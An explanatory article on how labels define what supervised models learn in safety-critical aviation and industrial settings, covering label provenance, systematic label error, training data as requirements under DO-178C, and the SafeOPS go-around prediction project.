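# Data labelling as the specification of what a model learns: label provenance and quality in safety-critical machine learning

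## What labels are and how a model learns from them

Supervised learning is a method of building software from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, with a label, which is the answer the software should give for that input. A training procedure compares the labels with the answers of a mathematical function, called the model, and changes the numbers inside the model until the two mostly agree, so no engineer writes the rule for getting from input to label. Engineers then run the model on new inputs that have no labels. Software that finds tumours in X-ray images, or pedestrians in the view of a car's camera, is usually built this way.

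### A model that detects landings

*Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) uses the example of a fictional unmanned aircraft that has to detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. The usual device is a weight-on-wheels switch, which closes when the undercarriage takes load, but Banks and Ashmore rule it out for rough ground. Instead, a neural network (a model made of many simple connected calculations) sorts readings from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor into four classes: in air, on approach, landing and landed.

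Two classes are enough to show the mechanism: "landed", meaning that the aircraft is touching the ground, and "airborne". A few training examples might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Height by laser altimeter (m) | Airspeed (m/s) | Vertical jolt (g) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 38 | 0.1 | airborne |
| 2 | 31 | 0.1 | airborne |
| 0 | 27 | 1.4 | landed |
| 9 | 26 | 0.2 | landed |

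The last row is a case that worries Banks and Ashmore, a very smooth touchdown in wet conditions. Stray reflections make the altimeter read high and the accelerometers register almost nothing, so the readings resemble those from flight, and only the label identifies the row as a landing.

For each row, the model estimates the probability *p* that the aircraft has landed. In the simplest version, it multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results into a score, and converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the estimates are too. A loss function measures the disagreement between *p* and the label. Cross-entropy, a standard choice, equals −ln *p* when the label is "landed" and −ln(1 − *p*) when the label is "airborne". If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 for the label "landed" and about 2.3 for "airborne".

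Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, one example after another, over many passes. If *y* = 1 stands for "landed" and *y* = 0 for "airborne", each example pushes the score by an amount proportional to *y* − *p*. When *p* = 0.9, a correct label of "landed" pushes the score up by 0.1 units, while a mistaken label of "airborne" pushes it down by 0.9. The more confident the model already is in the correct answer, the more a wrong label pushes the score away from it.

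A neural network may have millions of weights instead of three, but the procedure is the same. The *Concept Paper* on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines supervised learning by these steps, using the term "cost function" for the loss. Apart from the sensor readings, the label is the only part of the calculation that represents what the aircraft did.

### Training, validation and test sets

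A large enough model can come close to memorising its training labels, and agreement with those labels is then weak evidence that it will do well on new examples. So developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers, and the test set to measure the finished model. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines the test set as sharing no data with the other two.

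Assigning rows at random is not enough to keep the sets separate. Two readings taken a tenth of a second apart during the same touchdown are nearly identical, so a model trained on one will do well on the other even if it has learned nothing general. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) call this leakage in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* and warn that it makes performance estimates biased and unreliable. For landings, the obvious precaution is to put all the readings from each flight in the same set.

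In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask for "verification data" in addition to the developers' own test data. A team with a different mindset from the developers' collects this data to try to break the model, and the developers never see it. Hawkins and colleagues argue that developers who know a particular failing example can always find a model that gets it right, but may leave the underlying general weakness unfixed.

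Testing reveals two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to detect what the model is meant to detect, such as an answer of "airborne" when the aircraft is on the ground. A false alarm is the reverse, an answer of "landed" in flight. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 landed readings and 9,000 airborne ones, and the model produces 30 misses and 45 false alarms. Its miss rate is 3 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 0.5 per cent, but its overall accuracy of 99.25 per cent doesn't show the difference between the two rates.

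Developers can trade misses against false alarms by changing the value of *p* above which the answer counts as "landed". Whether to raise or lower it depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which the standard loss does not reflect. Abrecht and colleagues point out that cross-entropy takes no account of the fact that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers have to add that information themselves, for instance by giving some examples more weight in the loss.

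### Truth, record and label

All these counts come from comparing the model's answers with labels. Whether this also compares the answers with reality depends on where the labels came from. An accident at Warsaw in September 1993 shows how much labels and reality can differ. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed fast, with a tailwind, on a wet runway. According to the official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), the right main wheels touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, and the left main wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

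To say when an aircraft landed, someone has to define landing, for example as first contact with the ground or as contact on both sides. Once they have chosen a definition, the landing time is a fact about the world, and that fact is the ground truth.

A record is what a person or machine wrote down about the event, usually for a purpose of its own. Under the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Technical Reporting Directive #40* (2025), large US airlines report a "wheels-on" time for their domestic flights. The US government uses the data to monitor punctuality and inform consumers, and whole minutes are precise enough for that. If two wheels touched down nine seconds apart, both touchdowns would usually fall within the same minute, so the reported time would not show the gap.

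Some recorded times are substitutes or estimates rather than direct observations of the wheels. FAA's *OOOI Data*, a help page of the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists several feeds of landing times in order of preference. Where none of them covers a flight, the FAA can substitute the time the aircraft crossed the runway threshold, which is within seconds of touchdown. According to the page on estimation techniques in FAA's *ASPM*, its database of flight performance, the agency estimates a missing "Actual Gate In Time" by taking the wheels-on time, which may itself be an estimate, and adding the median taxi time of other flights by the same carrier at the same airport in the same hour.

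The label is distinct from both the truth and the record. It is the answer that somebody derives from the record and attaches to a training or test example, and the steps in deriving it can add errors. All three differ in a widely used mushroom dataset that has only two classes, "edible" and "poisonous". *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the dataset's labels to a field guide to North American mushrooms. Species of unknown edibility were put in the poisonous class, so for a harmless species that nobody had tested, the truth is "edible", the record is "unknown" and the label is "poisonous". This caution was sensible for people picking mushrooms, but the dataset does not preserve which species were unknown, so a model trained on it learns the precautionary labels as if those species were known to be poisonous.

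Machine-learning engineers routinely call labels "ground truth", and much of the confusion between error against the labels and error against reality comes from that phrase. The ISO/IEC standard defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, with a note that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real-world value.

Högberg and colleagues go further and reject the idea that a dataset can hold *the* truth. In their view, people construct every ground truth by choosing instruments, categories and experts, and different choices would have produced a different one. This is hard to dispute as an account of definitions, and the two touchdowns at Warsaw support it. But a label can still be wrong under a given definition. If touchdown means first contact, "airborne" is the wrong label for the nine seconds after the right wheels touched.

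Labels come from four main sources. Human annotators look at each example and supply the answer. In one project that Högberg and colleagues mention, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices. Measuring instruments supply the answer directly. For example, many wheels-on times come from electronic devices aboard airliners, according to the flight-level page of FAA's *ASPM*. Existing algorithms can generate labels for a new model to learn, without anyone looking at the individual examples. Finally, labels can come from operational records that people keep in the course of other work. Industrial plants already keep emergency shut-off logs and maintenance records, and *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) puts the extra labelling cost of reusing them at close to zero.

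### Random and systematic label error

A label error is random when it is equally likely for every input. For example, an annotator who watches video of landings might press the wrong key once in every hundred readings, on hard and soft landings alike. These errors have no pattern that a model could learn from the sensor readings.

A systematic label error recurs for a recognisable kind of input. For example, engineers might take their labels from a test aircraft with a weight-on-wheels switch on each main leg, and label a reading "landed" only when both switches close. This rule labels firm, level touchdowns correctly, but when the aircraft touches down gently on one side, it always mislabels the readings as "airborne" until the second leg takes the load. Those readings have features in common, and a model can learn to output "airborne" whenever those features are present.

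The research literature draws a finer division. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sets out three cases:

- Noise "completely at random" depends on neither the input nor the true class.
- Noise "at random" depends on the true class alone, as when an annotator overlooks 3 per cent of landings but wrongly reports a landing in only 1 per cent of airborne readings.
- Noise "not at random" depends on the input as well, which makes it the systematic kind.

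In the first two cases, a small table of probabilities called the noise transition matrix describes the errors completely. When the noise depends on the input, the probabilities change from one example to the next, so no single table can describe the errors. The same paper suggests that random human slips are probably easy to fix, and that errors on inputs people find hard to classify seem harder. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that not all researchers accept the three-way split, which it traces to a classification of missing data.

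### Why a wrong label matters twice

An application is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or do serious damage. Detecting that an aircraft has landed is one example. On the A320 that crashed at Warsaw, the ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) would extend only if both main legs carried at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed load on both legs. Neither condition was met for nine seconds, during which the aircraft travelled 755 metres along the runway. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people aboard died. Excess speed, the tailwind and standing water also contributed. The landing logic was a rule written by engineers, not a learned model, but the accident shows the harm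 that can result when a system fails to detect a landing.

If a model is trained to do this job using labels from the pair of switches, the first harm comes in training. Each one-sided touchdown is labelled "airborne", so the model learns that such readings mean "airborne", and the loss falls as it gets better at repeating the mistake. Abrecht and colleagues warn that wrong labels can introduce systematic errors into a model.

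The second harm comes in testing. Suppose the test set contains 100 landings, five of them one-sided, with labels from the same switches. For the first seconds of those five, the model outputs "airborne", which matches the labels, so the test records no misses. A better model that detected first contact would score worse, because its correct outputs would count as false alarms. Developers who chose between the two by score would pick the dangerous one. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) describes the general problem in operational systems, where a score may reflect consistency with the labelling process more than true predictive validity.

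Properly separating the datasets does not protect against the problem here. EASA treats two datasets as independent when they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence. A training set and a test set can meet that condition even if every label in both comes from the same two switches.

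## Why labelled data take the place of a written requirement

Engineers who build conventional safety software write down what it must do before anyone writes code. They break a requirement on the whole system into high-level requirements, which state what the software has to achieve. From these they derive low-level requirements, which state how it will do so, often in pseudo-code or formulas, in enough detail that a programmer can code each one without guessing. The governing standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which US and European regulators both accept.

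The A320's rule for extending its ground spoilers sets thresholds for load and wheel speed, and is detailed enough to be a low-level requirement. A programmer can code it in a few lines. A reviewer can trace it to those lines and to the higher-level requirement it serves, and can see without a flight test that a touchdown on one leg may not satisfy it. The rule was wrong for the landing at Warsaw, but because it is readable, anyone who objects to it can point to the condition on both main legs.

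A trained neural network contains only weights, not written requirements. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two standards bodies that are writing joint guidance on machine learning in aircraft, describe a machine-developed low-level design that engineers cannot trace directly to functional needs. The FAA (2024) reports the same difficulty. Coverage testing is also less useful. Engineers normally measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that no test reaches may point to a missing test or an unwanted function. But *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent.

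### Training data as low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore argue that the training data are an abstract form of the missing low-level requirements. In conventional development, low-level requirements determine what the code does, while in machine learning the training data determine what the model does, in combination with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. Anyone who wants confidence in the model's behaviour therefore has to examine the data as a reviewer would examine requirements. The argument covers only the trained model. The learning algorithm is ordinary software, and engineers can write requirements for it in the usual way.

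In the landing example, the high-level requirement is still written down: classify the landing status from the sensor readings. But no lower-level requirement specifies which accelerations amount to a landing. Banks and Ashmore think this gap is inherent in using machine learning, because if engineers could detail the exact behaviour they wanted, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related job.

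They then take seven checks that DO-178C applies to low-level requirements and work out what would achieve the same intent for training data. The result is nine areas in which developers need confidence:

| Check on low-level requirements | What the training data must be or do |
|---|---|
| Comply with the high-level requirements | Be sufficient; address normal and robustness behaviours |
| Be accurate and consistent | Be syntactically and semantically correct; be self-consistent |
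| Be compatible with the target computer | Be compatible with the target computer |
| Be verifiable | Be verifiable |
| Conform to standards | Conform to standards |
| Be traceable | Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Be algorithmically correct | Relate to that intent; contain no bias; be syntactically and semantically correct |

Every traditional check has a counterpart, which Banks and Ashmore take as a sign that the nine areas are necessary, though they don't claim that nine are enough. They leave several "meta-considerations" out of the table, including where the data came from, who controlled them and how much pre-processing they needed. Leaving these out is awkward for labels taken from operational records, because the kind of error a label contains depends heavily on its origin.

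The landing classifier illustrates the areas. An imagined team records a light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in various weather, then uses a generative tool to produce similar artificial examples. The data must be varied as well as numerous to be sufficient. If nobody collected landings in heavy rain, the operator may have to keep the unmanned aircraft out of heavy rain until somebody does. Such gaps also bias the data, and the generative tool can amplify that bias. For robustness, the team would include landings in which one sensor has failed, such as a height reading of 100 feet while all the other sensors indicate a landing. Banks and Ashmore would not include three simultaneous failures, which they consider unreasonable to expect the system to handle. In a conventional project, the team would write each of these decisions in a document, where a reviewer could dispute it.

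Self-consistency is harder. Banks and Ashmore give the example of a smooth touchdown on a wet runway, whose label contradicts its readings. Two contradictory sentences in a requirements document would stop a review until someone chose between them, but training runs even when two rows in a dataset contradict each other. Banks and Ashmore suggest searching for examples that share a label but have very different readings, and adding another sensor if the existing ones cannot separate the classes. The search would probably find the wet landing, but it would not show whether the label or the altimeter was wrong. In this case the label is right, but someone would still have to find out what the aircraft did to know that.

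### Test data as the requirement

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that the test data serve as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. The developer and the customer would agree on the test data at the start of the project, and the developer would then assemble whatever training data produced a model that did well on the test data.

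Their example is a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles. The specification first fixes the test set at 40 per cent fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights. It then sets target scores for each condition. On a fine day, when there are many pedestrians, the model has to recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians and 80 per cent of vehicles. On a fine night, the target is 85 per cent for both.

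The two proposals describe training data in nearly equivalent terms, "low-level requirements" and "a design specification", because DO-178C treats low-level requirements as a product of the design process. The main difference is that Kuwajima and colleagues give the test data a separate and prior role. They object to the common practice of splitting one dataset into training and test sets, because the two sets then resemble each other while their relationship to operating conditions stays unknown. This is a good objection, and it favours their scheme over any that uses leftover data as the test set.

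Their scheme, however, specifies the conditions and the scores but not how the test examples get their labels. A team could match the mix of weather and daylight exactly but take every label from an unsuitable record, and so specify the wrong behaviour precisely. Some of the regulators' language has the same omission. Bezzecchi and colleagues list characteristics that the FAA has described to industry, including the "precision" of a model. This measures how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output specified in the data, so a model that reproduces a wrong label counts as precise.

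### What the ideal model outputs

The loss function makes it possible to work out exactly what a set of labels specifies. Take one particular input, and suppose that it occurs many times in the training data, sometimes with the label 1 and sometimes with the label 0. Let *q* be the share of those examples with the label 1. If the model outputs *p* for this input, its average cross-entropy loss on them is

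*L*(*p*) = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). It is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the loss is lowest when *p* = *q*. Squared loss, the other common choice, is also lowest there. Its average is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and the slope of that average, 2(*p* − *q*), is zero when *p* = *q*.

The result holds for all inputs together if there are unlimited data, the model is flexible enough to give every input its own output, and training finds the lowest loss. The best possible model then outputs, for each input, the probability *q* of the label given that input. The true state of the world does not appear in the derivation. Real projects never fully meet these conditions, but collecting more data with the same kind of labels brings a model closer to *q*, which matches the truth only if the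 labels do.

Suppose a model has to warn of failing pumps, and 100 situations look identical in its sensor readings. The pump is failing in 30 of them, but the maintenance records mark only 18. The model that best fits these records assigns a failure probability of 0.18 to all 100, with an average loss of 0.471. A model that assigned the true probability of 0.30 would have a loss of 0.509, so training would push it away from the right answer. If a missed failure is three times as bad as a needless warning, the system should warn whenever the probability is above 0.25. It would warn in all 100 situations if the model assigned 0.30, but at 0.18 it warns in none.

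It is also impossible to work back from 0.18 to the truth without knowing how the records go wrong. Let *t* be the true probability of a failing pump in these situations, *m* the missed-positive rate (the share of true positives with a negative label) and *f* the false-positive label rate (the share of true negatives with a positive label). Then

*q* = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*.

The 18 marks might all be on failing pumps, with the other 12 of the 30 failing pumps left unmarked. Or they might be on 15 failing pumps and three healthy ones. The records might also be entirely correct, with only 18 pumps failing instead of 30. All three cases produce the same *q*, and therefore the same ideal model.

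Correct labels can still produce the wrong behaviour, as the smooth, wet landing shows. Suppose 1,000 sets of readings have this misleading pattern, 990 from flight and ten from real touchdowns, and every label is right. The ideal model gives each set a 1 per cent chance of being a landing, which is the best estimate possible from those sensors, and with any ordinary threshold it classifies all 1,000 as airborne. In this respect labelled data are a weaker requirement than the sentence they replace. A written requirement to detect every landing applies to the ten rare cases as much as to any others, whereas training gives each pattern influence according to how often it occurs with each label.

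### Where the comparison breaks down

Labels are also not the only thing that determines the output. Developers often give one class more weight in the loss. If each positive example counts *w* times, the ideal output changes from *q* to

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.18 and *w* = 5, that comes to 0.52. The same pumps and labels now produce a model that rates failure as slightly more likely than not. Including each positive example five times in the training set has the same effect. Developers who forget they have done this may read 0.52 as a real probability.

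The structure of the model can also prevent it from reproducing *q*. In the simplest landing model, a weighted sum of the readings, a larger jolt can count as evidence for landing or against it, but not both. If moderate jolts usually mean touchdown and very violent ones usually mean turbulence, this model cannot learn the pattern, however good the labels are.

These influences weaken Banks and Ashmore's argument less than they seem to, partly because Banks and Ashmore mention the algorithm and the structure themselves. Engineers also choose the weights, the sampling and the structure deliberately and can write them down. Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to record all these settings, including the initial parameters and the random number seeds, so that someone else can repeat the training. Such a record makes it possible to calculate how the settings affected *q*, but it doesn't show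 whether *q* was right.

Inputs that never occur in the data are a bigger problem. The loss is an average over the examples, so the model's output for an input that isn't among them doesn't affect the loss. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a function used during take-off. Its operational design domain (the conditions under which it is designed to work) covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, at speeds up to Mach 0.4. Because there are too few data on take-offs below sea level, they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above and leave lower altitudes to the surrounding software. They also note that heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, which might be discovered only in service.

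A network that receives such an input still produces an answer. A conventional program does too, but a reviewer can read its code to see what the answer will be. Kaakai and colleagues use the category "novelty" for inputs that are even harder to catch. These inputs pass every check against the listed limits but should have been excluded, because whoever defined the domain left out a parameter that matters.

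Even where there are labels, they may not determine which model training produces. The four invented rows in the earlier landing table fit at least two simple rules, "landed if the airspeed is below 29 metres per second" and "landed if the vertical jolt is above 0.15 g". For an aircraft on a slow, calm approach, 40 metres up, at 28 metres per second and with a jolt of 0.1 g, the airspeed rule gives "landed" and the jolt rule gives "airborne". A set of requirements that permitted both rules would count as incomplete. More examples would rule out one or both, and unlimited data would remove the disagreement for every input that occurs. In a real project with many sensors and a finite dataset, some disagreement remains, and the training procedure and its random starting point determine which rule the model learns.

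The most fundamental objection to calling labelled data a specification is that developers call some labels wrong by appealing to a requirement stated in words. If the data were the whole specification, no label could be wrong, because there would be nothing to check it against.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that written requirements can extend to the labels themselves. It starts with the rule that a self-driving car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this it derives requirements for the part that detects pedestrians, which must identify them from 50 metres away and place them within 50 centimetres of their actual position. It then sets requirements for the data, which a labelled image can fail to meet. Every pedestrian in the images must have a correct label, and the box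 drawn around each one must contain the whole person and be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.

Readers can also check a written requirement for errors. Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 metres in their requirement by assuming that a car on a damp road can comfortably slow by about 20 km/h per second, and so needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. But at that rate the car would stop in three seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h, and travel only 25 metres. The other 25 metres may be an intended margin or a mistake. A reader could not have found this discrepancy by looking through thousands of labelled photographs.

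Labelled data replace only the bottom layer of requirements, the detailed rules that nobody was able to write. The labels largely determine what the model learns, but what it *should* learn still has to come from somewhere else. Taken as a slogan, "training data provide the requirements" leaves this out. Banks and Ashmore's scheme allows for it, because one of their nine areas is whether the data relate to the intent of the high-level requirements.

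### When an algorithm already supplies the answer

Sometimes the detailed rules do exist. Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works for Collins, describe it as a compact neural network that replaces a computationally intensive algorithm. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the route to certification. Collins and the FAA worked together for more than a year and agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA approved.

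Collins deliberately chose an easy case. DO-178C has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Recommended Cruise Level is at level D because it only gives advice and the pilot makes the decision. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains that only a subset of the standard's objectives applies at that level, and concludes that a machine-learning system can meet them.

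That the algorithm exists may matter as much as the low stakes. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides on aviation uses, Cofer (2023) describes a group of applications where machine learning is "not necessary", because alternatives exist, but saves memory or computing time. Cofer suggests that engineers may be able to demonstrate that the network in these applications has no unintended functions.

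If an algorithm always returns the same output for the same input, developers can label any input by running the algorithm on it. They don't have to wait for a rare event to happen and be recorded. Each input has one label, so the ideal model under squared loss is an exact copy of the algorithm, and any difference between the two is an error that developers can measure. If there are only a few numerical inputs with known limits, they can compare the network with the algorithm at closely spaced points across the whole range, which solves much of the problem of unsampled inputs. The algorithm serves as the detailed requirement, and the labels are samples from it.

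Engineers can store corrections for a neural network's errors. Some versions of ACAS X, a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, use large tables of precomputed advice, and researchers have proposed replacing the tables with small neural networks. A "safety net" is a much smaller table that holds the right answer for each point where the network is known to fail. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents the technique as a way to certify neural networks. Engineers need the original table to list the failures.

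The algorithm can still be wrong. If its model of fuel consumption were poor, a network trained on its output would recommend the same poor altitudes, and comparing the two would show perfect agreement. But engineers can inspect the algorithm, test it against measured fuel use, correct any fault they find, and regenerate all the labels.

This assumes that the algorithm produced the labels, which the published accounts of Recommended Cruise Level do not confirm. Collins described to the FAA how it collected and curated its datasets, but neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports what the network's expected outputs were or who or what produced them. Running the algorithm would be the obvious method. The alternative would be to use the altitudes that aircraft flew in the past, but those would be a different kind of label because crews don't always fly at the most efficient level. Air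 traffic controllers may assign another level because of traffic, or a crew may descend to escape turbulence, and the reason can't be recovered from a flight record that contains only the altitude. A network trained on such records would learn the altitudes that crews flew under those constraints and recommend them to later pilots.

The approval is therefore encouraging for networks that imitate a trusted algorithm, at least where the stakes are low. It is much weaker evidence about functions like landing detection on rough ground, where no algorithm can produce the answers and developers must get them from people, instruments or records.

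## How an operational record becomes a label

Reusing operational records as a source of labels takes little effort, but several people or systems handle the information before a machine-learning engineer sees it. The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2018), a professional network for engineers in this field, treats such reuse as a safety matter. In its guidance, the SCSC notes that systems pass data to one another, sometimes over long periods, and convert data from old uses to new ones.

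### From event to label

Suppose the seal on a factory pump starts to leak at ten on a Monday night. On Wednesday, a technician on a routine round notices a puddle and replaces the seal by three in the afternoon. The technician writes up the week's jobs on Friday at four and picks "mechanical, other" from a menu for this one. The maintenance system stamps the entry with Friday's time. Two years later, an engineer who wants to predict pump failures extracts the log, matches it to the pump's vibration readings, and labels every reading from the 48 hours before an entry as "failing".

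Every reading from the 41 hours in which the pump was failing is labelled "healthy". The readings labelled "failing" all come from a pump with a new seal. Widening the window to 100 hours would capture the 41 failing hours, but also 59 hours in which the pump was sound. The log is adequate for the plant's purposes, because an entry on Friday afternoon is soon enough for ordering parts and accounting for working hours.

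Information can go missing before anyone writes anything down. This leak ran unseen for more than a day, and a leak that no technician ever passed would leave no entry. Technicians may also decide that an event isn't worth recording, such as a drip they stopped by tightening a nut, since the job used no parts. Entries can also appear without a fault. If technicians replace sound seals on a schedule, an engineer who counts every new seal as a failure will overcount failures.

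The event then has to fit one of the available categories. "Mechanical, other" covers both leaking seals and broken couplings, and no later processing can separate them unless the technician also wrote a comment. Codes can also have meanings that outsiders don't know. Hernández, Beller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete data pipeline description and ML solution*, examined a year of weather reports from Frankfurt airport and found the cloud-height field blank in about 42 per cent of them. The blanks appeared alongside a code meaning that there was no cloud below 5,000 feet, so they indicated good weather, not missing data. The rainfall field had the opposite problem. It was always filled in, but always with zero, so a check for missing data would have passed it as complete.

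Storage can make a record harder to trace. Airlines shared flight recordings with Hernández and colleagues under data protection agreements, and software replaced sensitive items such as dates and callsigns with codes that analysts cannot reverse. Analysts could still tell that two recordings came from the same day, but not which day. This protects crews, but it also means that analysts can't easily look up the flight elsewhere when they doubt a label.

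### Finding go-arounds in aircraft tracks

Those recordings belonged to SafeOPS, a European research project on go-arounds. A go-around is an abandoned landing in which the aircraft climbs away and usually comes back for another attempt. On a runway that handles both take-offs and landings, it can end up too close to an aircraft that has just departed. Pilots prioritise flying and navigating over talking, so the tower controller may hear about the go-around late. SafeOPS aimed to predict go-arounds while the aircraft was still a few miles from the runway. Controllers said a prediction was most useful at 4 nautical miles, because after that it is too late to change the plan for a waiting departure.

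The main records were ADS-B messages, in which aircraft broadcast their identity and position. The project used messages received around Frankfurt and Munich from April 2018 to February 2020. It added the airports' half-hourly weather reports, and used flight recordings from the airlines Iberia and Pegasus for exploration. ADS-B messages do not record whether a crew has abandoned a landing, so software had to infer this from the aircraft's track.

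The software first separates the stream of messages into flights by date and callsign, which assumes that no callsign occurs twice in a day. It removes implausible values, repeated rows, and cases where the aircraft's next departure appears under the callsign of the flight that has just landed. It also compares each aircraft's "on ground" flag with its calculated height above the airport and changes the flag if they disagree. An algorithm then divides each flight into phases such as descent, approach and landing, with conditions for moving from one phase to another. A flight on approach enters the go-around phase when three things hold:

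- its altitude shows a rising trend,
- its ground speed shows a rising trend, and
- its vertical speed is positive.

The trends come from smoothed data, and thresholds determine how much of a rise counts.

This rule needs the end of the track, but the model has to make its prediction when the aircraft is still 4 miles out, so the model is not meant to imitate the rule. Some controllers told the project that they would be happy with a fast, reliable alert once a go-around had begun. Running a version of the labelling rule live might be enough for that.

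The rule can miss go-arounds that begin early in the final approach, when altitude and speed change little. Hernández, Beller and colleagues (2022) reply in *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management*, a conference paper on the same work, that most of these start more than 10 miles out, before any prediction point, and so do not matter for the tool. That is reasonable for the tool, but the data can't show how common early go-arounds are. The project's figure of about 1 per cent beginning before the 8-mile mark includes only those the rule detected.

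False positives are also possible. If an aircraft lands and then departs under its old callsign, and the cleaning step fails to cut off the departure, the track shows the aircraft descending and then climbing and accelerating, much as in a go-around. An aircraft might also meet all three conditions if a controller tells it to climb during its approach for an unrelated reason.

Even a correct go-around label doesn't record why the crew went around. Some crews decide to do it themselves, often because the approach is unstable, and others do it because a controller orders it, perhaps with another aircraft still on the runway. The tracks look alike and get the same label. Hernández and colleagues expected from the start that the ordered go-arounds would be very difficult or impossible to predict, because nothing in the data shows that a runway is blocked.

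Many approaches never received a label. The software discarded tracks with too many outliers, too few data points or no segment on the ground. The Munich data contain 264,418 departures but only 219,488 approaches. Arrivals and departures at an airport roughly balance, so about one arrival in six is missing. Hernández and colleagues describe such losses as usually minimal and attribute the shortfall at Munich mainly to poorer reception. The loss may still matter, because a crew that goes around and then diverts to another airport never reaches the ground at Munich, and the software could discard that track as defective.

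### How the project checked its labels

*Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes two checks that SafeOPS made on its labels. Analysts looked at the tracks of a sample of flights labelled as go-arounds to see whether the aircraft had gone around. They also compared the number of go-arounds found in certain months with counts from an air navigation service provider, the kind of organisation that employs air traffic controllers.

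The two checks work best together. Viewing tracks can reveal landings mislabelled as go-arounds, but not go-arounds mislabelled as landings. The monthly totals can reveal missed go-arounds, but 20 missed and 20 false ones would cancel out and leave the total correct. If the sample shows few false go-arounds and the totals agree, few can have been missed, at least in the months compared, though neither check identifies which flights are mislabelled.

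Beller and colleagues explain that inspecting the landing labels directly was nearly impossible because there were so many. The Munich data contain 773 labelled go-arounds, about 3.5 per 1,000 approaches. If the rule had missed one in ten go-arounds, about 86 would be hidden among the 218,715 labelled landings, and an analyst choosing landings at random would have to view about 2,500 tracks to find one. A targeted search would be quicker, for example among flights labelled as landings in which the aircraft climbed at any point.

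The flight recordings might have provided a stronger check. They contain a reading about every second, compared with every ten seconds for ADS-B, and include the position of the flaps and the state of the thrust reversers. The project's plans mention them as a possible form of validation. Comparing both records of the same flight would show which individual labels disagreed, but the recordings cover only two airlines and part of the period.

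### What the model achieved

The project tried nine models for each airport and chose one built from many small decision trees. It tested the final versions on a quarter of the data. In the table, precision is the share of predicted go-arounds that are labelled as go-arounds, and recall is the share of labelled go-arounds that the model predicted.

| Airport | Approaches | Labelled go-arounds | Precision at 4 miles | Recall at 4 miles |
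|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 370,855 | 1,318 | 90% | 43% |
| Munich | 219,488 | 773 | 91% | 21% |

The Munich percentages correspond to 41 correct predictions among 192 go-arounds, with four false alarms. A program that always predicted "landing" would be right more than 99.6 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy does not show how well a model predicts go-arounds. SafeOPS chose to predict few go-arounds with high precision so that controllers could treat an alert as almost certainly correct. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, the project concluded that the tool could improve safety in complex situations but that false predictions could reduce the airport's capacity.

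The low recall is partly due to the label. If controllers ordered half of the go-arounds for reasons absent from the data, even an excellent model might predict only the other half. Nobody can calculate recall for the predictable go-arounds alone, because the labels don't distinguish them from the rest.

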